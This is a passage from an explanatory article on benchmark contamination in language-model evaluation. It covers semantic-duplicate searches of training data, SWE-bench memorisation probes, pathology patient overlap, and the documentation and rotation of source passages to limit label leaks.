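Yang and colleagues also measured how much training on rephrased test items raises a score. After Llama 2 13B was trained on a rephrased version of the MMLU test set, its accuracy on the original test rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Training on a Chinese translation of the questions and options still raised it to 80.9%. On GSM8K, rephrased items raised the model's accuracy from 28.7% to 95.3%, and the original wording raised it to 100%, so rephrased items produced 93% of the gain from exact copies. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on rephrased Python solutions, and to 48.2% after training on solutions in C. GPT-4, then the strongest model available, scored 67.0% on HumanEval.

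These figures come from an extreme case. The models trained on a version of every test item and on no other text, and in the MMLU runs they went through the set sixteen times. The experiment shows that a paraphrase carries the label almost as well as the original does, but it didn't test the effect of a few stray paraphrases among a trillion tokens.

### A search followed by a judge

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy, the LLM decontaminator, that uses embeddings only to select candidates. For each test item, it retrieves the *k* training examples with the highest similarity. A strong language model, originally GPT-4, then judges whether each one is a rephrased version of the test item. This removes the need for a similarity threshold. Because the model compares the two texts directly, it can distinguish Janet's problem from the one about the hens.

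To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues assembled sets of 200 pairs, half of them rephrased items and half random pairings. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that really are rephrased) and recall (the share of rephrased pairs that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guessing gives about 0.5. The MMLU columns in the table show the lowest and highest scores across three subjects.

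| Method | MMLU, rephrased in English | MMLU, translated into Chinese | HumanEval, rephrased in Python | HumanEval, translated into C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA BERT) | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Embeddings (multilingual BERT) | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 | – | – |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

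Embeddings do better here than their reputation suggests, but they are unreliable. The multilingual model scored 0.985 on US history questions in Chinese and 0.111 on the same subject in English, for no obvious reason. The decontaminator never scored below 0.94, but its test was easy because random pairings are simple to reject. In real use, the judge is given only the training examples that most resemble the test item, and most of those may not be rephrasings of it.

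The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the training set. With *M* training examples and *N* test items, the method needs *M* + *N* embeddings, *MN* quick comparisons and *kN* calls to the judge. Yang and colleagues describe the overhead as moderate. For HumanEval with *k* = 1, the judge checks only 164 pairs, however large the training set is. Embedding the training set takes the most computation, and for the larger datasets they searched only samples, such as 16 gigabytes of the pretraining collection RedPajama.

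The best-known result concerns CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model. The decontaminator found rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 items in it, or 12.8%. For example, one HumanEval item asks for a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, and CodeAlpaca contains the same request in other words. This match may not be a leak, because the exercise is so elementary that a model could write it without having trained on HumanEval. There is stronger evidence in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of source code, which included a HumanEval task about "happy" strings with its invented definition and all its examples intact. The developers of StarCoder had removed files containing HumanEval's descriptions or solutions from their training data, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues point out in a blog post about the tool, but the decontaminator still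 found matches for 26 items in a small sample of that data.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same two steps on a larger scale in February 2026. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and searched it for semantic duplicates of problems in four benchmarks. Semantic duplicates are a broader category than the rephrased samples that Yang and colleagues looked for, because a problem and its semantic duplicate may have different stories.

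The researchers studied two programming benchmarks, MBPP, which has elementary problems, and CodeForces, which has competition problems. From the 0.1% of training examples most similar to each test item, they took up to 100 candidates in each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged every pair of test item and candidate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the pairs that Flash flagged.

The researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts pose the same task. It did worse when the test item was a special case of the training example, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category as duplicates.

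That last rate is low, but duplicates are rare, so most of the judge's hits could still be wrong. If 1 candidate pair in 100 is a real duplicate, then among 10,000 pairs the judge could accept up to 545 of the 9,900 non-duplicates and at most 100 real duplicates. The second pass is meant to remove these false hits, and the results depend heavily on how well it works.

Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues treat both figures as lower bounds, since the judge makes more false negatives than false positives and they searched only 1% of the pretraining data. The CodeForces figure would have been 28.4% if they had checked only the most similar training example for each problem, as Yang and colleagues did for CodeAlpaca.

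The headline numbers cover several quite different things. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type:

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
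| A more general problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The first four rows are rephrased samples in the ordinary sense, and they make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The last row is by far the largest. Judging by the published examples, it probably includes a pair that matches an MBPP task about zeros and ones in a string with a textbook exercise on finding the largest sum in a list. The same well-known algorithm solves both. In another example, MBPP asks for the volume of a sphere, and the "duplicate" is a three-line function from the web that computes it. Any large collection of code will contain such a function. The 100% figure for MBPP is therefore believable, but it reflects how basic the test is at least as much as it reflects leakage.

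Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
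| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters. The Olmo team had already decontaminated this data, which probably removed some of the easy matches before the search began, and nobody designed these filters to find different problems that the same algorithm solves. But the table shows that developers who report decontaminating their data have usually ruled out only near-verbatim copies. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the methods disclosed for nine models released up to late 2025. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check based on meaning, and it gave no details.

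### Can better searches keep up?

Embedding the 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight H100 processors. At that speed, embedding all of Olmo 3's pretraining data on the same processors would take roughly 200 days. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* calls embedding methods prohibitive for large datasets, which is true for a university group. A company that trains models on thousands of such processors could finish in a day or two, so its obstacle is more a matter of priorities.

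To reduce the compute needed, Spiesberger and colleagues used their judge's verdicts to train two smaller open models as duplicate detectors. On pairs held back from training, the MBPP detector had a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 89.3%, and the CodeForces detector had 97.3% and 83.6%. Both were trained and scored on the judge's own labels, so they will repeat its systematic errors.

For small datasets, thorough checking is already practical. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of 1,535 training tasks for AI agents that work in a computer's command line. Its developers compared every task with 3,251 test items, only about 5 million pairs, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. They left out the reference answers, which is sensible for catching reworded tasks but would miss a label that had leaked on its own.

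A different approach is to make text matching more flexible. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds phrases similar to a query while respecting word order. The tool looks up phrases in a sorted index of the whole corpus, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It also tries words with similar meanings and allows small insertions and deletions.

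Searching for rephrased text is difficult because there are so many possible wordings. If each word in a ten-word phrase had ten possible substitutes, a search would have to check ten billion phrases. SoftMatcha 2 builds the phrase one word at a time and drops any partial phrase that doesn't occur in the corpus, which eliminates most combinations early. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of test searches finished in under 0.3 seconds.

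Yoneda and colleagues tried a flexible search on 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They cut each question into runs of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80% of the runs had a close match in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and the flexible search added 36. The researchers read those 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. The wording differed slightly in 18 of them, sometimes only by a comma, and in the other 11 the corpus contained the same problem with different numbers.

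A label can leak through ordinary prose. In one of the cases found, a web page contained the sentence from an MMLU question about how charges flow in direct current, almost word for word, followed by the answer, "in one direction".

SoftMatcha 2 found only 36 extra questions out of 2,564, a much smaller share than the 76% and 100% that Spiesberger and colleagues report. The gap is partly because they searched different data for different benchmarks, but mostly because SoftMatcha 2 detects a much narrower kind of similarity. It compares single words and cannot match "U.S." with "United States". It would probably also miss the paraphrased question about Janet's ducks, which turns "breakfast" into "morning meal" and rearranges the clause about the muffins. Its index for the full corpus takes up 21.6 terabytes. However, it can search an entire corpus and return few enough new hits for a person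 to read them all, which makes it a good complement to an embedding search of a sample.

### Do semantic duplicates raise scores?

To test whether duplicates affect performance, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. In the table, "seen" items are those whose duplicates were in the training data. The control is a second benchmark from a related field, where a gain would suggest that the model had learned something more general.

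| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Control, before → after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

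On MuSR, the semantic duplicates were new stories with the same solution. Training on them improved performance on both the seen and unseen halves of the benchmark as much as training on exact copies did. Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain on the unseen half shallow generalization because it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on ordinary examples from the Olmo data that resembled the mysteries changed little, so similarity of topic does not explain the gain.

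If the unseen half gains just as much, however, the model cannot be recalling labels. It has learned how this type of mystery works, and it might have learned that equally well from new mysteries that matched no test item. None of the training conditions included such mysteries, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of duplication from the effect of practice. The training examples also included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that solves 91.6% of these mysteries. Some of the improvement came from this teacher, since accuracy with exact copies reached only 82.5%, instead of 87.1%, when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini supplied the reasoning.

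The ZebraLogic results are mixed. Exact copies improved accuracy on both halves, paraphrases had almost no effect, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy to about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that those puzzles and their worked solutions differed too much from the real test. Training on similar-looking examples from the Olmo data lowered accuracy even more, to 22.9%, so fine-tuning may have hurt accuracy here for reasons unrelated to duplicates. Olmo 3 had also already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles, so it had seen many of the puzzles labeled "unseen".

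MBPP has the same problem of prior exposure, because every item has a duplicate in the Olmo data. It is also the only case where the control improved. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model scored nearly 12 points higher on HumanEval, which looks like a real gain in programming ability.

The two flat controls are weak evidence. Olmo 3 scores 28% on the control for MuSR, a set of detective stories on which guessing gives about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance might show no progress even if it had become slightly better at solving such stories. The control for ZebraLogic asks science questions, so it might not detect an improvement at logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

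### A realistic dose

The fine-tuning runs above used only duplicates, so the researchers also tried a more natural mixture. They had found that about 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for an MBPP item were real duplicates, or about 4 duplicates per item in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. After ten passes through this data, accuracy on the *unseen* mysteries was as follows.

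| Model | Before | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates, which the paper calls soft contamination, raised scores 10 to 11 points above training on clean data in all three models, and the differences are statistically significant. On the seen mysteries, the advantage was 13 to 17 points. The consistency across models is the paper's best evidence that soft contamination can distort a score at plausible rates. Only the company behind the Qwen models can inspect their pretraining data, but the clean and contaminated runs started from the same model, so earlier exposure is unlikely to explain the gap.

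The dose may be unrealistic. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are common on the web, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. Long, artificial detective stories probably have far fewer natural duplicates than tasks like finding the volume of a sphere. Ten passes is also a lot of repetition. For Olmo 3, there was no difference after five passes, and over the next five the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. Finally, each mystery has two suspects, and the models started at or just above the level of guessing, so some of their gain may have been basic competence at an unfamiliar task.

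### Where a leak ends and practice begins

Almost everyone would agree that the duck-egg paraphrase is a leak, but cases where the wording stays close and the answer changes are harder to judge. Yang and colleagues found one in GSM8K itself. In the test item, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. A training item has the same structure, but Diane is 16 and will reach that point at 30. The answer, the two relatives' current combined age, is 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. A model that had memorised the steps of Diane's solution would get Emil's question right, even though her answer would be wrong for it.

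One view is that such examples contaminate the test. Yang and colleagues worry that a model trained on them memorises solution patterns and then fails on other kinds of problems, so its score overstates its mathematical ability. They leave the question open. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that the number of examples matters. A model that has trained on three GSM8K-style questions may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may answer the next by filling in a familiar pattern. In that case, its score no longer measures reasoning. On this view, the score is misleading whether or not anyone copied the test.

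The opposing view is that people and models normally learn from problems similar to those they will be tested on. Students prepare for exams this way, and nobody considers it cheating. Benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH provide official training sets for such practice, and no sharp line separates those sets from the tests. Yang and colleagues found that the MATH training set contains rephrased versions of 79 of the 5,000 test items, including a question about three-digit multiples of 11 that appears in both sets with slightly different wording. A programmer who knows the standard algorithm for the largest sum in a list and recognises that it also solves a puzzle about zeros and ones has shown the skill that a programming test should reward.

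Spiesberger and colleagues raise a stronger version of this objection against their own work. Developers may now be trying to cover every common task in training rather than to build models that cope with unfamiliar ones. If the resulting models are useful, their shallow generalization might not matter. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this point but reply that developers should then say openly that their tests no longer contain unfamiliar problems. They add that even flawless performance on familiar kinds of task may not carry over to new ones.

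Both sides have a point, because they use the score for different purposes. Training on 10,000 practice problems is fine if the score is meant to show whether a model can do grade-school arithmetic problems, but it is a serious concern if the score is taken as evidence of reasoning in general. The number of similar examples matters less here than whether the gain carries over. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend publishing, alongside each result, a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. By that standard, their MBPP duplicates look more like practice than their MuSR duplicates do.

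A maintainer who wants to protect labels can use a simpler rule and count any text that gives away the original answer as a leak. A paraphrase of the ferry item in English or Chinese still gives away 11:25, and so does a puzzle about a bus with the same three numbers. A version with a different departure time doesn't reveal the label, although it still reveals the method. This rule works well for tests with short, specific answers but badly for programming tests, where the label is itself a method. Any web page that explains how to compute the volume of a sphere has in effect published the label for a problem that asks for that computation.

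## Why publish where a question came from?

A label can be public before the benchmark exists. Test writers often take their text from a web page, and the same page may contain the answer or a strong hint. This is the derivative leak, which a held-out set does not prevent. Angulo and colleagues consider it endemic in expert fields such as law, clinical genomics and cybersecurity, where an answer usually has to be on the public record before anyone can use it as a label.

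Some evidence suggests that a question's source matters. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* gives a contamination rate of 1.1% for WinoGrande, whose creators wrote its sentences from scratch, and far higher rates for tests built from websites. Most of the contaminated items in the report's six benchmarks appeared online with their answers. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that a search of the web corpus C4 found no labels that had leaked because someone had put a dataset online. But that search counted only exact matches, and Sainz and colleagues mention test items in C4 that came from GitHub.

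### The star rating beside the review

Jacovi and colleagues use Amazon product reviews to illustrate the problem. In sentiment classification, a model reads a review and decides whether the writer liked the product. The cheapest labels are the star ratings, which reviewers have already supplied. The benchmark's creator copies the text, stores the rating as the label and shows the model only the text.

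A crawler that visits the product page collects both the review and its rating. A model that trains on the page can learn which rating goes with which review, and may later recall the rating instead of judging the text. Encrypting the benchmark file would not prevent this. Jacovi and colleagues therefore count such reviews as compromised even if the model never trained on the benchmark itself.

Other labels come from web pages in the same way. Benchmark creators have used links in Wikipedia articles as labels for which phrases refer to the same thing, published summaries of news articles as reference answers, and emojis as labels for the emotion in a message. Jacovi and colleagues advise against using automatic labels like these in benchmarks.

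Source records don't measure how often a model remembers a particular rating. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) cites work showing that language models memorise MovieLens, a collection of film ratings used to test recommendation systems, and that this can inflate results. But MovieLens is popular and widely copied, whereas a kettle review may appear on only a few pages. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, including up to 10 copies of a test set in the training data barely changed accuracy. Many of the reviews that a cautious maintainer discards would probably have done no harm.

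### Why hand-written labels can leak too

Suppose a benchmark creator takes a forum post about a loaf that failed to rise and asks a professional baker what went wrong, and the baker writes "the water was too hot". This label is new, but if someone replied to the post years ago with the same diagnosis, a model that memorized the thread can give the right answer without being able to diagnose the problem itself. Jacovi and colleagues warn that such cases are hard to detect when the connection between the page and the label is subtle.

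The hints can be spread across many pages. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models answer questions about films, which people discuss at length online. Before release, its creators gave three leading models the questions with only the film's title and year. They report memorisation rates of 39% to 41% but discarded only 151 of the 779 questions (19%). The remaining 628 probably include some that at least one of the models can answer without seeing the film, though lucky guesses may account for part of the difference between these percentages.

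### Turning the advice into a procedure

The third strategy in Jacovi and colleagues' paper is to release the source context with the benchmark as documentation, and to find and discard items whose source context gives the answer away. Releasing the context lets other people repeat the search and catch items the maintainer missed. Discarded items can still be used as training data.

A maintainer could carry this out in four steps:

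1. For each item, save the page's address, the date of capture and the text around the passage used.
2. Search the web for distinctive phrases from the item, and save any other page that discusses the same material.
3. Remove the supplied context from the saved text. Give a person or a strong model the question and what remains, and see whether they can recover the label. Repeat with the question alone.
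4. Keep the item if the saved text doesn't help, and drop it if the text gives the label away. Reserve doubtful items for training or practice, or rewrite them.

The first step takes real work. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, audited a benchmark of 470 questions about venture-financing documents, in which every label came with a supporting quotation and a pointer to the source. Alam first matched documents by their identifiers, which proved unreliable, then checked the text itself, but still could not check 49 items. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) keeps fuller records. For each source, it lists the address, a quality grade, a short reason for the grade, and whether the source supports the answer. For calculated answers, it also includes the intermediate values.

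The third step removes the supplied context because a reader who has the whole page can often solve the item honestly. Anyone with the ferry notice can work out 11:25, which is the skill the item tests. Asking the question alone provides a baseline, since people and models sometimes guess correctly. In the invented results below, a model makes ten attempts under each condition.

| Item | Label | What else the page contains | Correct, question alone | Correct, with the rest of the page | Decision |
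|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the ferry arrive on a foggy day? | 11:25 | Ticket prices and a map | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Did this reviewer like the kettle? | Yes | Four stars out of five | 5 | 10 | Drop |
| Which of four causes stopped the loaf rising? | Water too hot | Three replies: one blames the water, one the flour, one the oven | 3 | 6 | Reserve |

The ferry item is clean because the harbour's page does not list arrival times in fog. The kettle item would fail even if a person had labelled it by hand. The loaf item is doubtful because the replies narrow the choice without settling it, and ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish 3 from 6. The capture date also matters, because this item will fail if the person who posted the question returns next year to confirm that the water was too hot.

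The procedure does not suit tests of factual recall. If a question asks for the year of a treaty, any page about the treaty contains the answer, but the test measures how well a model remembers such pages.

Discarding items can also distort a benchmark. Alam's audit flagged 36 items. For 17, the text shown to the model lacked the evidence. For another 17, the text held every number needed, but the answer had to be calculated, so there was no passage to quote. Neither problem is a leak. Removing the flagged items eliminated eight of the benchmark's 60 tasks, seven of which involved calculations. A maintainer should check which kinds of question the filter removes and write replacements for them.

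### Software repair, where the answer is public by design

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began when someone reported a fault on GitHub and a developer published a fix with tests. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and succeeds if its change passes the tests. The developer's fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution. The report, fix and tests are all public, so a strict reading of Jacovi and colleagues' advice would have ruled out the entire benchmark.

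OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, but this did not remove tasks that had leaked into training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns each. All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini gave details of a fault in Django, a web framework, and the corrected line of code.

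OpenAI does not say how many tasks showed such recall. GPT-5 also had the gold patches while it wrote its questions, although a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The experiment therefore shows that all three models had trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

A leak can raise a score when a test requires something the task description omits, because a model that remembers the fix then has an advantage over one that is only good at programming. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI traces that information to the project's release notes. A maintainer who checked only the original fault report would have missed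 those notes, so the second step of the procedure includes a wider search. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common recall is. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece and noted when a model supplied details it had not yet been shown. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or tests on more than 18%. The second figure is better evidence of a leaked label, because the first also counts naming the right file, which a programmer who knows Django could often do.

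They then disguised the code by renaming, reordering and rewriting parts of it without changing what it does. On the full set of 500 tasks, the success rates of three models fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model's rate fell by 14.4 points, but that was on 300 tasks chosen for the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the task description lowered success rates by at most 2 points. This suggests familiarity with the projects more than memory of the test items. Whether such familiarity is contamination depends on what the score is supposed to measure, since an employer might welcome a model that already knows Django.

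The disguise might also make tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but if the model's successes had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that a single small comparison could easily miss.

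Some leaks were visible without any experiment. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 tasks that a GPT-4-based agent had solved and found the solution in the bug report or its comments for 82 of them. The same was true for 37 of the 112 tasks it had solved in SWE-bench Verified. A reader who carried out the third step before release would have caught these leaks if they had kept the report's text in view. A maintainer therefore needs to read the supplied context too, because here it contained the answer.

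OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probe found fewer leaks there and no complete gold patch. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It did so because of poor task quality rather than leakage, but both problems stem partly from reusing public material. Developers wrote the reports and tests in that material for one another, so the descriptions can omit things that the tests require. Model developers can still filter such benchmarks themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged problems from the headline scores.

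### What source identifiers made possible in pathology

In pathology, published identifiers allowed outsiders to find a leak by comparing lists. Several benchmarks ask models questions about microscope slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Each slide has a barcode that identifies the hospital or laboratory it came from, the patient and the slide. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, used these barcodes to calculate

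case overlap = test patients who also appear in the training set / all test patients

WSI-Bench's training set contained 83.1% of the patients in its own test set and every patient in the test set of another benchmark, WSI-VQA. WSI-VQA's training and test sets shared no patients, but every test patient came from an institution that was also in the training set. The shared institutions matter because laboratories stain and scan slides differently, and a model can learn to recognise those differences instead of the disease.

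Zhang and colleagues also tested one published model on a benchmark that contained both leaked and clean patients. In four comparisons, it scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on the leaked patients. The sizes of the gaps are very uncertain. The largest comes from a comparison with only 14 clean questions. The model got 9 of them right, and one more correct answer would have nearly closed the gap. The four comparisons also overlap, since one cancer type appears both alone and in a larger group. The evidence for the patient overlap itself is much firmer, because it rests on exact barcode matches.

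Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators publish slide, patient and site identifiers and keep part of the test set private. They also want developers to list their training sets, report any overlap with the benchmark, and give separate scores for clean and leaked items. They note that matching barcodes gives only a lower bound on the overlap, since it misses slides that have lost their barcodes. Many collections of cropped slide images have no patient identifiers.

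### Searching the web before release

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) requires question writers to check whether an answer is already public. The benchmark has 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 online discussions, and the model receives the complete discussion with each question. The writers search the web for distinctive phrases from each question and its options, and for any events it names. If they can recover the answer from a summary or transcript elsewhere, they must rewrite or exclude the question.

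Liu and colleagues then tested models without the full discussion. Accuracy averaged 35.4% with only the discussion's title and opening post and 38.0% with only the question, compared with 43.9% with the full discussion and 25% for guessing. The researchers conclude that such cues are insufficient, but the models kept most of their advantage over guessing. Wording that gives away the answer could explain this as well as memory could, so these figures do not show that the search failed. They do suggest that a web search should be followed by a test with real models.

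In another check, the 18 models averaged 43.6% on Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018 and 44.9% on Hacker News discussions from early 2026. If the models had relied on memorised pages, the older discussions should have been easier. But the two sites differ in many other ways, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out contamination.

### Does publishing the source help a cheat?

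The obvious objection to publishing sources is that it shows dishonest developers, and models that can browse the web during a test, where to look for the answers. Jacovi and colleagues do not consider cheating, so their paper does not address this objection.

Publishing the source of an item that has passed the procedure carries little risk, because the source page does not contain the answer. A map from questions to their sources helps a cheat mainly with items that should have been dropped. Even without it, a cheat can often find the page by searching for a sentence from the supplied context, or have a strong model write the missing label. The risk is greater when the question doesn't reveal its origin and the maintainer has overlooked a hint on the source page. Publication then helps honest critics and cheats equally.

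Accidental leaks are a more practical concern. If a maintainer publishes each question beside the full text of its source page, a crawler can collect both, and a model can learn a connection between them that was not on the web before. In the translation experiments by Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, paired material raised scores far more than either half alone. The source text should therefore be in a separate file that crawlers cannot read.

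Identifiers can create a similar problem. SWE-bench names each task after the project and the number of the pull request, the GitHub page that contains the fix. Gemini recited from memory when given only an identifier, which suggests that such a name can also trigger recall. A maintainer can avoid this by giving test items random names and separately storing the list that links them to their sources.

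### How much to publish

| Option | What outsiders can check | What it exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full source context | Whether the page gives away the label | The page's text and location | Copyright, privacy and another copy to crawl |
| Full context on request | The same, once the maintainer agrees | Little to the general public | The maintainer chooses who may check, and may stop replying |
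| Identifiers only | Overlap with other datasets, and the page if it is still online | The page's location | Pages change or disappear |

Publishing the source pages in full allows the most scrutiny, but the maintainer may not have the right to republish them. LongSocialBench replaces usernames with pseudonyms and removes personal details that its reviewers notice, but searching for an exact sentence could still lead to the original discussion.

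Identifiers take little space and can be enough for an audit, as the pathology case shows. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the image addresses released with CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, adequately document its sources. The final ruling was that they do, because anyone can use them to inspect an image's origin. For web pages, this works only while the page stays online and unchanged, and an outsider can't learn from the address alone which hints the page contained on the day of capture.

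For most benchmarks built from web pages, it seems best for the maintainer to publish the addresses and capture dates in a separate protected file and give the saved pages to researchers who ask for them. Publishing a hash of each saved page (a short code computed from its text) would let those researchers confirm that the copy they receive is unaltered. If the pages are freely licensed and contain no personal information, the maintainer can include them in the protected file so that researchers don't have to ask.

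## Does supplying context with the question make deliberate contamination harder?

A test item without supplied context has one label, and that label never changes. A developer who wants to cheat needs only the question and the label, and a model that has stored the pair gets the item right for as long as the benchmark exists. Supplying a passage can make this harder:

1. The maintainer writes a question whose answer depends on a passage that the model receives with it.
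2. A stored pair of question and answer is then correct only for the passage it came from.
3. The maintainer can replace the passage, which changes the label while the question stays the same.
4. A model that repeats the stored answer now gets the item wrong, while a model that reads the passage does as well as before.

Jacovi and colleagues do not make this argument, because they set aside deliberate cheating and do not intend the source context to be given to the model. They come closest in an appendix that describes turning an item into a template. For each round of testing, the maintainer draws one variant at random, gives it to every model, and does not use it again. Jacovi and colleagues call this a partial defence that takes significant effort. It would also hinder a cheat, who cannot know in advance which variant the maintainer will draw.

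### One question, four passages

Suppose the maintainer of the ferry item publishes the question "When does the ferry arrive on a foggy day?" with one notice and writes three more that stay private.

| Notice | Departure | Normal crossing | Extra time in fog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (published) | 9:40 | 85 minutes | 20 minutes | 11:25 |
| B | 10:15 | 85 minutes | 20 minutes | 12:00 |
| C | 9:40 | 70 minutes | 20 minutes | 11:10 |
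| D | 9:40 | 85 minutes | 35 minutes | 11:40 |

A model that memorised 11:25, the answer for notice A, and gives it every time scores 25% over the four notices. It scores zero if the maintainer leaves notice A out of the test. A model that reads such notices correctly 80% of the time scores about 80%.

A more capable model scores higher when it cheats. Suppose a model reads with 60% accuracy but recites the stored answer when it recognises notice A. Its expected score is (1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 70%. In the formula *p*(*r* − *a*), *p* is now the share of the test that uses published notices, so the leak adds 0.25 × (1 − 0.6), or 10 points. If the test used only notice A, the leak would add 40 points.

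Supplying a passage that never changes gives no protection against a developer who deliberately trains on the questions and labels. A model that has memorised the answers scores 100%, just as it would with no passage. Many reading tests have this weakness. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand published research papers, argues that recalling isolated content is generally not enough, because the answers require evidence from several parts of a long document. That is a reasonable reply to the worry that a model has trained on the papers, but it does not address training on the questions and labels, because a memorised answer is no harder to recite when the paper is long.

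### How LastingBench replaces the evidence

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to four existing tests of question answering over long documents. Questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue require facts from several documents, while each question in MultiFieldQA uses only one.

The method first looks for items that a model may have memorised. It makes three checks:

- **Remove the passage.** A model that still gives the correct answer does not need to read.
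- **Reword the question without changing its meaning.** A model that answers only the original wording may depend on having stored it.
- **Change the question so that it contradicts the original.** A model that still gives the old label may be reciting it.

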